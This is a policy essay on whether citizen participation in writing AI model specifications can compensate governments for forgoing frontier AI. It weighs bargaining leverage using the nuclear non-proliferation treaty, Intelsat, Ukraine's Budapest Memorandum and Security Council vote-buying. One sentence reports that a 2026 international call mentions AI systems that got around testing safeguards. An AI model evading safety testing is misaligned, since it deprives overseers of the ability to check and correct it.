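# Why citizen participation may be worthless to governments as compensation for AI restraint

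## A say over AI models in exchange for not building them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Restraint is a government's commitment not to develop frontier AI, or not to let anyone develop it on its territory. A country that accepts restraint will want something in return, and others could offer it a say in how the remaining AI models behave.

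A say over AI models could go to a country's government or to its citizens. Giving it to citizens looks more democratic and keeps decisions about AI out of diplomatic disputes. But governments, not citizens, sign agreements, and a government may place very little value on a say it does not hold. If so, citizen participation is poor compensation for restraint, though it may have other benefits.

### What a government gives up

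A state that agrees not to build frontier AI gives up military capability and the income from an industry that would otherwise pay wages and taxes at home. It also loses independence, which is harder to value. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), a state without frontier AI has two bad options. It can adopt foreign systems and depend on whoever controls them, which exposes it to cut-offs and data theft and leaves it no control over the values those systems embed. Or it can limit adoption and risk falling irreversibly behind, economically and militarily. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies avoid both by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together, which a state that had agreed to restraint could not do.

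Countries would lose different amounts by agreeing not to build AI models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. China would have to close a working industry. Nearly every other country would give up only the possibility of building one, which is already remote for a small, poor country. Compensation therefore matters most for states that could plausibly build frontier AI, alone or in a group, and their restraint is also the most valuable.

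The limits under discussion in late 2026 are more modest than this. A campaign that began in September 2025 asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders jointly warned that they might be close to automating AI research (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). They wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).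 Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that same month to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers hold to common capability limits until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, likes the idea but expects it to fail without a global agreement, because "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them."

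A country could accept all of these and still build frontier AI, subject at most to a limit. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a deal in which most states renounce a technology altogether and a few keep it.

### The nuclear bargain

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). All other parties promise not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them from anyone or seek help in making them (Article II). They also accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities (Article III).

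In return they received promises of uneven quality. Article IV confirms their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, which an energy ministry can use. Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. Article VI commits every party, including those with weapons, only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

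The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), so nearly every state has accepted the bargain, but they are not content with it. The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus, and its president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime", as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports.

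Two details of the treaty are relevant to AI. Any say that non-nuclear states have under it belongs to their governments. Each party can vote on amendments, for instance, although no amendment passes without the approval of all the nuclear-weapon states. Under Article X, a party may also leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A government that feels cheated can therefore threaten to leave and build a bomb, which gives it leverage even where the benefits it received do not. The same threat might be much less convincing from a country that had stayed out of frontier AI for ten years, since it would have to catch up first.

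The comparison fails because AI models, unlike warheads, behave according to something like values, which people write down. A government that agrees not to build models could therefore bargain over what the remaining ones should refuse to do, which was impossible with the remaining warheads in 1968.

### What other countries could receive

The benefits proposed for sharing in AI agreements fall into four overlapping clusters. The first is money and resources, including aid, energy, modern power grids, and cash paid directly to residents of another country. The second is access to AI, with the provider deciding how much to give. It might share a narrow medical model and keep the general one, or offer a model one to three generations old through an interface that it monitors and can shut off. The third is security, from defensive technology to protection in war. The fourth, labeled "seats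 at the table," includes a part in testing frontier models, a place in a joint safety effort or an ethics commission, and actual decision rights over how and when to use the most advanced systems.

It also matters whether the provider is sharing benefits or power. Sharing power changes the balance between the two states, while sharing benefits makes the recipient better off but leaves that balance about where it was. The distinction is blurry, since a large enough benefit that nobody can revoke begins to resemble power. But a government giving up a serious AI programme may refuse anything less than power, because otherwise it has to trust a state that is pulling further ahead of it to keep providing benefits. A seat can be either a benefit or a share of power, depending on what its holder can decide.

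In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide the benefits differently, into development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. They have no separate category for seats. They describe benefits as an inducement that leading states could make conditional on joining common safety standards, or use to make losing the AI race look less damaging. They also note that a country that comes to rely on shared AI gives the provider a way to influence it, and that a share of the profits, though flexible, may do nothing for a country that wants a part in shaping the technology.

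A say over the models might fill this gap. It would directly answer the Uppsala memo's complaint about values without giving anyone the means to build a model.

### Who writes the rules for a model

A model specification, which some companies call a constitution, states how an AI model should behave and which values it should follow. It might determine how a model describes a disputed border or which police requests it refuses. For now, companies write these documents themselves. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for developers to publish the principles that guide their models and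 to be liable for whether the models follow them. These measures would let outsiders read the principles but would not give them a say in writing them.

Suppose twenty countries accept restraint and, as part of their compensation, get a say over the specification of the models that remain. In one design, their delegates sit on a council and vote on each amendment to the specification. Brazil's delegate, for example, votes as the Brazilian government instructs. This is government-held voice, meaning a vote, seat or veto that a government's own representative uses on its instructions.

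In another design, the same amendment goes to a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and then makes recommendations or decisions. Some of its members are Brazilian. They have citizen-held voice, which is influence held by people whom their government does not instruct. Brazilians have a say in both designs, but the Brazilian government has one only in the council.

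### Landemore's plan for a citizens' constitution

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, set out a version of the citizen design in August 2026. She would prefer to start with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, but thinks there may not be time, so her plan begins with the quickest stage and adds slower ones later.

The process would begin with a worldwide online consultation through the AI products people already use. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta reports a similar number for its own assistant. The companies' models would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, then combine the answers into an interim draft within months. Landemore wants the results broken down by region so that real disagreements stay visible. Next, participants would debate one another online in real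 time, with AI systems as facilitators, to test the draft and replace parts of it. In the last and slowest stage, countries would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally alongside referendums, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or supersede everything before it. Landemore wants the UN to convene the global assembly, partly so that technology companies don't end up owning a process they started.

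She acknowledges weaknesses in the opening stage, since the users of a few chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity and the models that summarise their answers are biased. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries, in which the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

Landemore objects to a few companies and a couple of governments deciding for everyone else. She does not offer governments citizen participation as compensation for restraint, but she still has to explain why they would take the resulting constitution seriously. In her account, it would bind them only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, with no court to enforce it but a loss of reputation for states that flouted it. Governments that refused to take part would also risk exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable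 arrangements for computing power and chips. Citizens would therefore set the standard, but much of the pressure on governments would come from material benefits that governments can grant one another or refuse. She does think a shared norm would give a coalition of states more leverage than it has now, when there is nothing to rally around.

### What states and citizens were offered in Geneva

The nearest thing to a worldwide forum for such questions is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most of the world's governments attended. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives over 3,000 people and 163 countries.

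The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and hold inclusive discussions. States take part on formally equal terms, which the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies as the source of both the forum's legitimacy and its difficulty in agreeing on anything of substance. The first round produced an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: building capacity to use AI, closing the divides in computing power and skills, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating more. None of these areas concerns who writes model specifications. The next session is in New York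 in May 2027.

The organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The EJIL: Talk! post by legal scholars likewise found that access to technology was the one recurring theme in states' statements. This suggests that governments want AI capacity and technology more than they want a say over AI, although nobody had asked them what they would accept for giving up frontier AI. The post also found states divided on values. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights. Governments that differ this much would probably fight over the wording of a model specification, so a vote on that wording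 would be worth something to them.

Citizens' Track on AI, a citizens' campaign around the Dialogue, wants to embed community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. It published its white paper on the day the Dialogue opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) explains that the scheme uses a "docking point" to connect engagement from the top, through global institutions, with assemblies at the bottom. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes docking points as spaces in which leaders "hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations across the world". In the campaign's submission to the organisers, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) urged them to make use of the public's desire to join the debate.

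The campaign asks for citizens to be heard and leaves the decisions with the people who already make them. It also says that participation cuts through geopolitical gridlock. If that is true, governments have their own reason to want participation, but the claim comes from the people recommending it.

### The objection

Nobody seems to have published the case against citizen-held voice as a single argument, so the version below combines its familiar parts.

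1. Restraint is costly to a government, which gives up income, military capability and independence.
2. A government will accept that cost only in return for compensation it can use.
3. To use something in dealings with other governments is to trade it, threaten with it or withhold it.
4. A government can do none of these with a voice that belongs to its citizens and that it does not instruct.
5. Citizen-held voice therefore compensates a government little for restraint.

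The Uppsala memo supports the claim that restraint is a sacrifice, at least for states that could have built frontier AI. Clare and colleagues' idea that access to AI can draw states into an agreement assumes that states want compensation they can use. In this argument, usable compensation gives a state leverage, the ability to obtain something from another party by offering, threatening or withholding something that party cares about. A government seems to gain no leverage from its citizens' voice in an assembly like the one Landemore proposes, because the members answer to no foreign ministry.

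The step most open to doubt is equating use with leverage. Governments value many things they never bargain with. A finance ministry can spend aid on hospitals, for example, without telling any other government. This is why the conclusion is "little" rather than "nothing", and most of the replies start from this objection.

One reply still concerns bargaining. A government whose citizens have the last word may be able to refuse concessions more convincingly, a tactic known as tying hands. Other replies appeal to legitimacy, the belief of those affected that an institution has the right to decide, and to domestic credit, the political support a government gains at home from an agreement. A government might also welcome a channel that weakens a rival government's control over information. If a citizens' assembly could witness what the other parties do, a government might also value it for assurance,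 meaning well-founded confidence that those parties are keeping the agreement.

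## What makes a benefit useful in bargaining between governments

The better a government's outside option (what it would have if it refused an agreement), the more it can demand. For example, when Intelsat was founded to run the first global satellite communications network, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system. Their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated for the best deal they could get, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with 60.1% of the votes.

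The Europeans did get some influence, because fourteen important types of decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. The United States had also promised to renegotiate the agreement, and its 1973 replacement capped the American share of the votes at 40%.

The participation condition requires that joining an agreement be worth at least as much to a government as its outside option, which is what it would get by not joining. An agreement can be excellent for the world and still fail this test for a particular country, usually because the country would get most of the added safety anyway. If twenty other countries will stop building frontier AI whatever Brazil does, Brazil enjoys most of that safety without signing, so it has no reason to join for it. The only safety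 that counts in favour of joining is the part that would be lost if Brazil stayed out, perhaps because other countries would then stay out too.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 10 from restraint. It would gain 5 from the added safety that depends on its joining, and 3 from the material benefits on offer, such as aid and access to AI models. Only the sum matters, and the gains total 8, which is 2 less than the loss, so the government refuses.

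The other parties could now offer the government a vote on the model specification. The vote will rarely change the outcome, so its effect on policy is worth only 0.5 to the government. But the government can also trade the vote for things it wants elsewhere, or threaten to vote against a text that another government badly needs, and this leverage is worth 2. The other parties could instead offer its citizens places on a panel with the same influence on the specification. That influence would also be worth 0.5 to the government, but the panel would give it no leverage.

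| | No voice | Government vote | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety that depends on joining | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Material benefits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect on policy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leverage | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of restraint | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Balance | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The vote is enough for the government to join, but the panel still leaves it 1.5 short, even though both have the same effect on how AI models behave.

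The zero for leverage is disputable, because a panel might strengthen a government's bargaining position by limiting its freedom to make concessions, a tactic that the economist Thomas Schelling described. The 0.5 may be too high, since a small country would have few places on a global panel allocated by population. The result also depends on the size of the gap. The panel would have been enough if the government had been only 0.4 short to begin with.

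The other parties could keep the panel and make up the missing 1.5 with aid rather than any kind of voice. They might even prefer this, because they would have to provide most of the 2 that the government expects from its vote, in favours and concessions. A panel requires them to give up less, and they could use the difference to offer something the government wants more.

The other parties would have to keep paying aid for as long as restraint lasted, and their reasons to pay would weaken over time.

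### Why promises weaken after restraint

The participation condition still applies after a government signs. At any time, the government can compare staying with leaving, and the other parties can make the same comparison. In the example, leaving is worth 10 at first because the government still has its engineers, its data centres and a model not far behind the best. Suppose it gives these up, and ten years later leaving is worth only 4. The other parties could then cancel the material benefits and take away the vote, and the government would still stay, because the 5 it gets from safety is more than 4.

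*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a technology race between a leader and a laggard, in which some discoveries harm both. The leader could pay the laggard not to race. But once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Paying everything upfront doesn't work either, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

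They find that sharing technology can succeed where payments fail. A laggard that receives some of the leader's other discoveries stays close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so its threat to do so remains credible. The bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, it exists only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

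This is a problem for frontier AI, because know-how that preserves the threat also keeps a country close to building what it has promised not to build. Access to a finished model through an interface avoids that danger, but the provider can shut it off, so it is more like the stream of payments that a laggard has reason to distrust.

A government considering restraint will also ask what would happen to a party that broke its word. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to cap the computing power used to train an AI model. Finke expects that if the great powers could not physically halt one another's AI development, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also recommends that a party be able to withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.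 A country that had given up its chips and engineers would be only four months into catching up when its notice expired.

### Ukraine's exchange of weapons for assurances

Ukraine is the best-known case of a state that gave up a strategic capability in exchange for promises. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers on its territory (Cruise, 2026, *The Budapest Memorandum*). This was the third-largest arsenal in the world.

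In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that all the nuclear warheads in Ukraine would go to Russia for dismantling and that Ukraine would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia would compensate Ukraine for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help with the dismantling, according to the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994). Ukraine would also receive security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain.

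The material part of the bargain went fairly well. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, the United States provided an initial $60 million, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power plants and forgave hundreds of millions of dollars in oil and gas debt, and Ukraine began shipping warheads.

The assurances followed in December 1994, in the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), better known as the Budapest Memorandum. In five of its six paragraphs, the three powers "reaffirm" existing commitments. They would respect Ukraine's independence and borders, use neither force nor economic coercion against it, and not attack it with nuclear weapons unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them. They promised to seek help from the UN Security Council only if Ukraine faced aggression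 "in which nuclear weapons are used". For any other breach, the remedy was consultation among the four countries, under the sixth paragraph.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Cruise notes that Ukraine called for the consultations and Russia refused to attend. That October, Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations, almost twenty years after signing it. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. On the memorandum's 32nd anniversary, in December 2026, Bill Clinton, one of its signatories, wrote that Ukraine had kept its side of the agreement and had every right to expect the others to do the same (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026)).

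This fits the argument about leverage quite well. Ukraine received the fuel and the debt relief while it still had warheads to hand over. Russia broke the promises that had to last after the warheads were gone, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

But Ukraine's outside option, keeping its nuclear arsenal, was not strong. The National Security Archive concludes from the documents that keeping the arsenal "wasn't really an option for the country in 1994", and its *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) describes the warheads as deteriorating. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* reports a finding by a researcher named Bogden that American officials blocked Kyiv's attempts to exchange the arsenal for real security guarantees. The two accounts are compatible. Other governments wanted the arsenal gone, but Ukraine could not easily keep it, and the United States would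 not give the guarantees Ukraine sought in return.

The assurances held for about twenty years after Ukraine lost its leverage, so the loss made them easier to break but did not make a breach certain. Nobody knows what Russia would have done if Ukraine had kept some of the weapons. A country with a working AI programme might start from a better position than Ukraine did and get better terms. Its position would probably also weaken faster, because rivals' AI models improve every few months, much faster than warheads do.

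### The price of a Security Council vote

A vote in an institution could be better compensation than an assurance, because the government that holds the vote can use it again whenever other governments want something from that institution. The evidence that governments will pay for such votes comes mainly from the UN Security Council.

The UN Security Council has five permanent members, which can veto resolutions, and ten members that serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) asked whether developing countries receive more foreign aid while they hold one of these temporary seats. They used data on American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. Because countries that win seats differ from those that don't, they compared the aid each country received while on the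 Council with the aid it received in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends.

On average, a country's aid from the United States was 59% higher while it was on the Council, and its aid from the UN was 8% higher. A typical developing country could expect an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. The average increase in American aid is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the increase in UN aid is not significant.

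The evidence gets much stronger when they sort the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Council members received essentially no extra American aid in the least newsworthy years, but nearly 170% more aid from the United States and 53% more from the UN in the most newsworthy ones. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so it is hard to explain this pattern by the kind of country that gets elected.

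Kuziemko and Werker tested innocent explanations for the extra aid by looking at its timing. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the year of the election, peaked in the second year of service and fell back to about its old level within two years of the country's departure. If a country had won both its election and the extra aid because it was becoming more prominent, or if its seat had drawn attention to its poverty, the aid should not have fallen so soon after the country lost its vote.

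Most of the increase in UN aid seems to have come through UNICEF, the UN's children's fund. The Security Council does not control UNICEF's budget, but every head of the agency since 1947 had been American. This suggests that the United States was paying through UNICEF as well as through its own aid.

Rotating members of the Security Council have so little voting power that it is puzzling anyone paid them at all. The Shapley-Shubik index supposes that members join a coalition one at a time, and it defines a member's power as the share of all possible orders in which that member's arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so a rotating member is decisive only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other rotating ones. This happens in fewer than 0.2% of the possible orders. Each permanent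 member has 19.6% of the power, according to a calculation by Barry O'Neill that Kuziemko and Werker cite.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues explain in *Bilateral or Multilateral?* why such a weak vote could still be worth buying. Even if all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes. Even a tenth or eleventh vote is worth having, because the research they cite finds that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points. The index doesn't capture this benefit of unanimity because it counts only whether a resolution passes.

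Dreher and colleagues also looked at how members voted, which earlier studies had not done. Their data cover 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. From 1960 on, American aid was about 42% higher for rotating members that voted with the United States every time in a given year. Members that disagreed even once saw no increase. Loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where the United States has the most influence, were each about 51% higher for consistently loyal members, though for the World Bank the difference from other members could be due to chance. The researchers controlled for a country's alignment with the United States in the UN General Assembly, but they acknowledge that something else could still explain both the votes and the money.

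Countries friendly to the United States tended to get American aid directly. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in the 1970s. Less friendly countries were more likely to get loans from the international lenders, which American voters watch less closely. Guinea, which usually voted against the United States in the General Assembly, was on the Council before the invasion of Iraq. Its World Bank money rose by $145 million in the year it won its seat.

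China may even have withheld a veto in exchange for a loan. On 29 November 1990 it let the UN Security Council authorise force against Iraq. According to a US congressman whom Dreher and colleagues quote, the American administration immediately unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China.

Yemen voted the other way, and the United States cut its aid, as Kuziemko and Werker note. Other governments can therefore threaten the holder of a vote as well as bribe it. Cuba, which was on the Council at the same time, opposed the United States throughout, but it had no American aid to lose. A vote gives a government leverage only to the extent that the government is free to use it, and a poor country that depends on one donor is less free. If restraint makes a country dependent on another state's AI models, it may face a similar threat whenever it votes on a specification.

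These studies are good evidence that government votes have a price, but weaker evidence that the price would be high enough to matter for frontier AI. An extra $16 million a year is very little compared with the cost of a serious AI programme. Kuziemko and Werker's main sample also left out rich countries, which are more likely to have such programmes and less likely to want aid. Germany would want other things for its vote, such as trade concessions, and nobody has measured the value of a vote in those terms. But the price rose steeply when decisions were more important, and decisions about the values of the world's most capable AI models might be very important. The 2 for leverage in the invented example could be too high or too low, and it would be near zero for a vote that nobody needed.

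### The votes in Forethought's proposal

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a tentative January 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, contains an unusually specific plan for sharing votes over AI, modelled on Intelsat. A group of countries would jointly develop AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Countries that stayed out of the project but also agreed to stop training frontier models, the restrained states in this plan, would be "in good standing" and receive benefits.

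The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, half divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes.

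Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, including changes to the fundamental parts of the model specification, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a change to a model's basic values. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would hold 7.5% of the equity. The restrained states would hold 10% but could not block any decision.

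Restrained states could not stop a united group of founders from rewriting the models' values, because the founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds required. But the founders' margin is only a third of a percentage point. If one of the smaller founders dissented, the other eight would have about 65% and would need roughly another 1.5 points. Restrained states could then bargain with their votes, though they would compete with any country that had bought equity.

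Even this opportunity might not arise for years. If only issued equity carried votes, the founders would hold 67 of 77 points, or 87%, until someone bought part of the 23%. The United States and any five other founders could then comfortably pass a change. Equity that companies bought would have a similar effect because it would carry no votes.

The restrained states would have less bargaining power than the rotating members of the UN Security Council. The permanent members always need four votes from the ten rotating members, so those votes are worth bargaining for. Forethought's founders could usually manage without the restrained states. They might still offer something for a unanimous result, as the United States seems to have done at the UN, but they would have little other reason to.

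It is also doubtful that restrained states would have votes at all. The main text of Forethought's proposal distributes votes by equity, which implies that they would. But its attached draft treaty lists "influence over the decisions" only among the benefits for members, which suggests that countries in good standing that do not join would own shares without votes. These countries would receive a fraction of the profits, paid access to some models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and commitments that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

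If countries did vote, each would have very little voting power. If 150 countries with a combined six billion people were in good standing, Brazil would hold about 0.2% of the equity. The proposed board of governors is for countries with more than 1% of the investment, so Brazil would not have a seat.

The draft treaty also leaves out the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree, so major decisions would need only two thirds of the votes. Small founders would lose their veto, and other votes would become somewhat more valuable when the founders disagreed. But the draft's list of major decisions is longer than the one in the main text, and includes amending the treaty and deciding whether a country is in good standing. The founders hold 67% of the votes, so by voting together they could strip a restrained state of its benefits, change the terms on which it had agreed to restraint,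 or abolish its vote. That state's vote would therefore not be much safer than an assurance.

Forethought proposes safeguards against broken promises for the founding countries. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, which nobody could use unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had succeeded. They would give Canada or the Netherlands something to withhold even after the United States had pulled far ahead. The restrained states would get neither switches nor any part of the models. Their protection against the misuse of AI would be a commitment to respect their sovereignty, like the one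 Ukraine received in 1994.

The founders get better terms because they have better outside options. The Netherlands and Japan are among them because the chip industry depends on both countries, and they could refuse to supply the United States or offer to supply China instead. Forethought treats this as bargaining power. It admits that the resulting membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends the arrangement as perhaps the only feasible one.

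The draft treaty, like the first Intelsat agreement, is an interim one. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Renegotiation was an opportunity for Intelsat's smaller members, and the American share of the votes fell. But a state that had stayed out of frontier AI until then would be renegotiating with the owners of AGI when its outside option was probably at its worst.

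A government's say over AI models can therefore be as weak as its citizens' say. A citizens' panel with real authority over the specification might even give Brazilians more influence over the models than their government would get from 0.2% of the votes.

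## Why a government cannot trade, threaten with or withhold its citizens' voice

The Brazilian government could promise even a 0.2% vote to another government. Suppose Japan wants AI models to refuse to help police identify faces in a crowd, and Brazil wants to sell Japan more beef. If governments vote on the model specification, Brazil can offer its vote in return for better access to the Japanese market. But if a worldwide panel of 1,000 people decides instead, chosen by lottery in proportion to population, Brazil's government would have no votes to offer. About 26 of the panel's members would be Brazilian, but the votes would belong to them.

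### Trading

The government cannot promise how 26 strangers will vote, because it does not know who they are until the lottery takes place, and they may change their minds as they hear the evidence. Opinion polls are of limited help. If polls suggest that the Brazilian members will support Japan's amendment, Japan has no reason to offer anything for votes it expects to get anyway. If they suggest opposition, Japan might offer something to change those votes, but the Brazilian government cannot deliver the change.

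The government could instead offer to campaign for the amendment at home. This would probably be worth much less to Japan than a vote. Japan would find it hard to tell whether the campaign had persuaded any of the members, especially if they voted by secret ballot, and Japan could also run its own campaign.

The Brazilian and Japanese members could agree to support each other's amendments, but neither group has any authority over beef. Rotating members of the Security Council received aid for their votes. A panel with power only over the specification leaves no room for trading votes for something of a different kind. Keeping the specification separate from other matters is also one of the main attractions of a citizens' panel, and it is hard to see how a design could keep this benefit without the drawback.

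### Threatening

Brazil can threaten another government only with a harm that it can choose to inflict or withhold. It has no such choice here, because it cannot order the Brazilian members to block an amendment or call them off once it has what it wants. It can only warn Japan that Brazilians are likely to vote against the amendment. Japan might find the warning useful, but it could get the same information from polls.

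The Brazilian members could rarely block anything on their own. If an amendment needed two thirds of the panel to pass, blocking it would take 334 members, so the 26 Brazilians would need 308 allies even if they all voted together. A government might, however, be able to cite a national panel with a veto as a reason for refusing a concession.

### Withholding

A government can withhold its vote by abstaining and vote as usual the next day, but it has no such control over citizens who take part whether or not it cooperates. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose an assembly that is deliberately independent in this way and would answer neither to AI companies nor to national governments.

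A government could still forbid its citizens to take part, or block the websites they use to do so. It could also refuse to support the last stage of Landemore's plan for a global constitution. National assemblies and referendums need public money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results, and Landemore acknowledges that only public authorities can provide these.

Whether a government would gain leverage by refusing to let its citizens take part depends on how much the other parties would miss them. A panel that claimed to speak for humanity would be much less convincing without any Indians, so India might get something in return for cooperating, but hardly anyone would notice if a small country were missing. Any government that tried this would also be silencing its own people, and so giving up what the other parties had offered as compensation.

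### Small countries on a large panel

On a panel of 1,000 people drawn from the world in proportion to population, a country of 1.45 billion would have about 177 members and a country of 10 million would have about one. Roughly half of UN member states have fewer than 10 million people. If the draw were purely random, a country of 10 million would have a 30% chance of having no members.

Dilution is a particular problem for the states whose restraint is worth the most. Apart from the United States and China, the countries that could plausibly build frontier AI are mostly medium-sized. Germany would have about ten seats, Britain eight, South Korea six, Canada five and the Netherlands two. Each would get fewer seats than Nigeria or Bangladesh, which would give up much less.

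The organisers could give each country the same number of members instead. Five members from each of the UN's 193 member states would make a panel of 965. But Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would have as many members as India, and the panel would no longer mirror the world's population.

Government votes weighted by population would be diluted in the same way. Small states often deal with this by forming a bloc and bargaining together, but that requires each government to commit its vote to the bloc, and no government could commit its citizens' voice.

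### A reward that everyone already has

Suppose any adult in the world can serve on the panel, whatever their government does. Brazilians would have the same voice whether or not Brazil accepted restraint, so the Brazilian government would have no reason to count that voice as a benefit of joining. In the earlier invented example, the government could no longer count the panel's 0.5, so it would be 2 short instead of 1.5.

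The other parties could allow only citizens of countries that joined the agreement and kept to it to serve. That would reward restraint, but citizens would lose their say because of their government's choices. A Brazilian who had campaigned against her country's AI programme would lose her place because of it, and people living under dictatorships would lose theirs because of decisions they had no part in.

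A government that gains little from its citizens' voice might not worry much about losing the panel either. The material penalties that Landemore expects for states that refuse to take part would hurt governments more directly.

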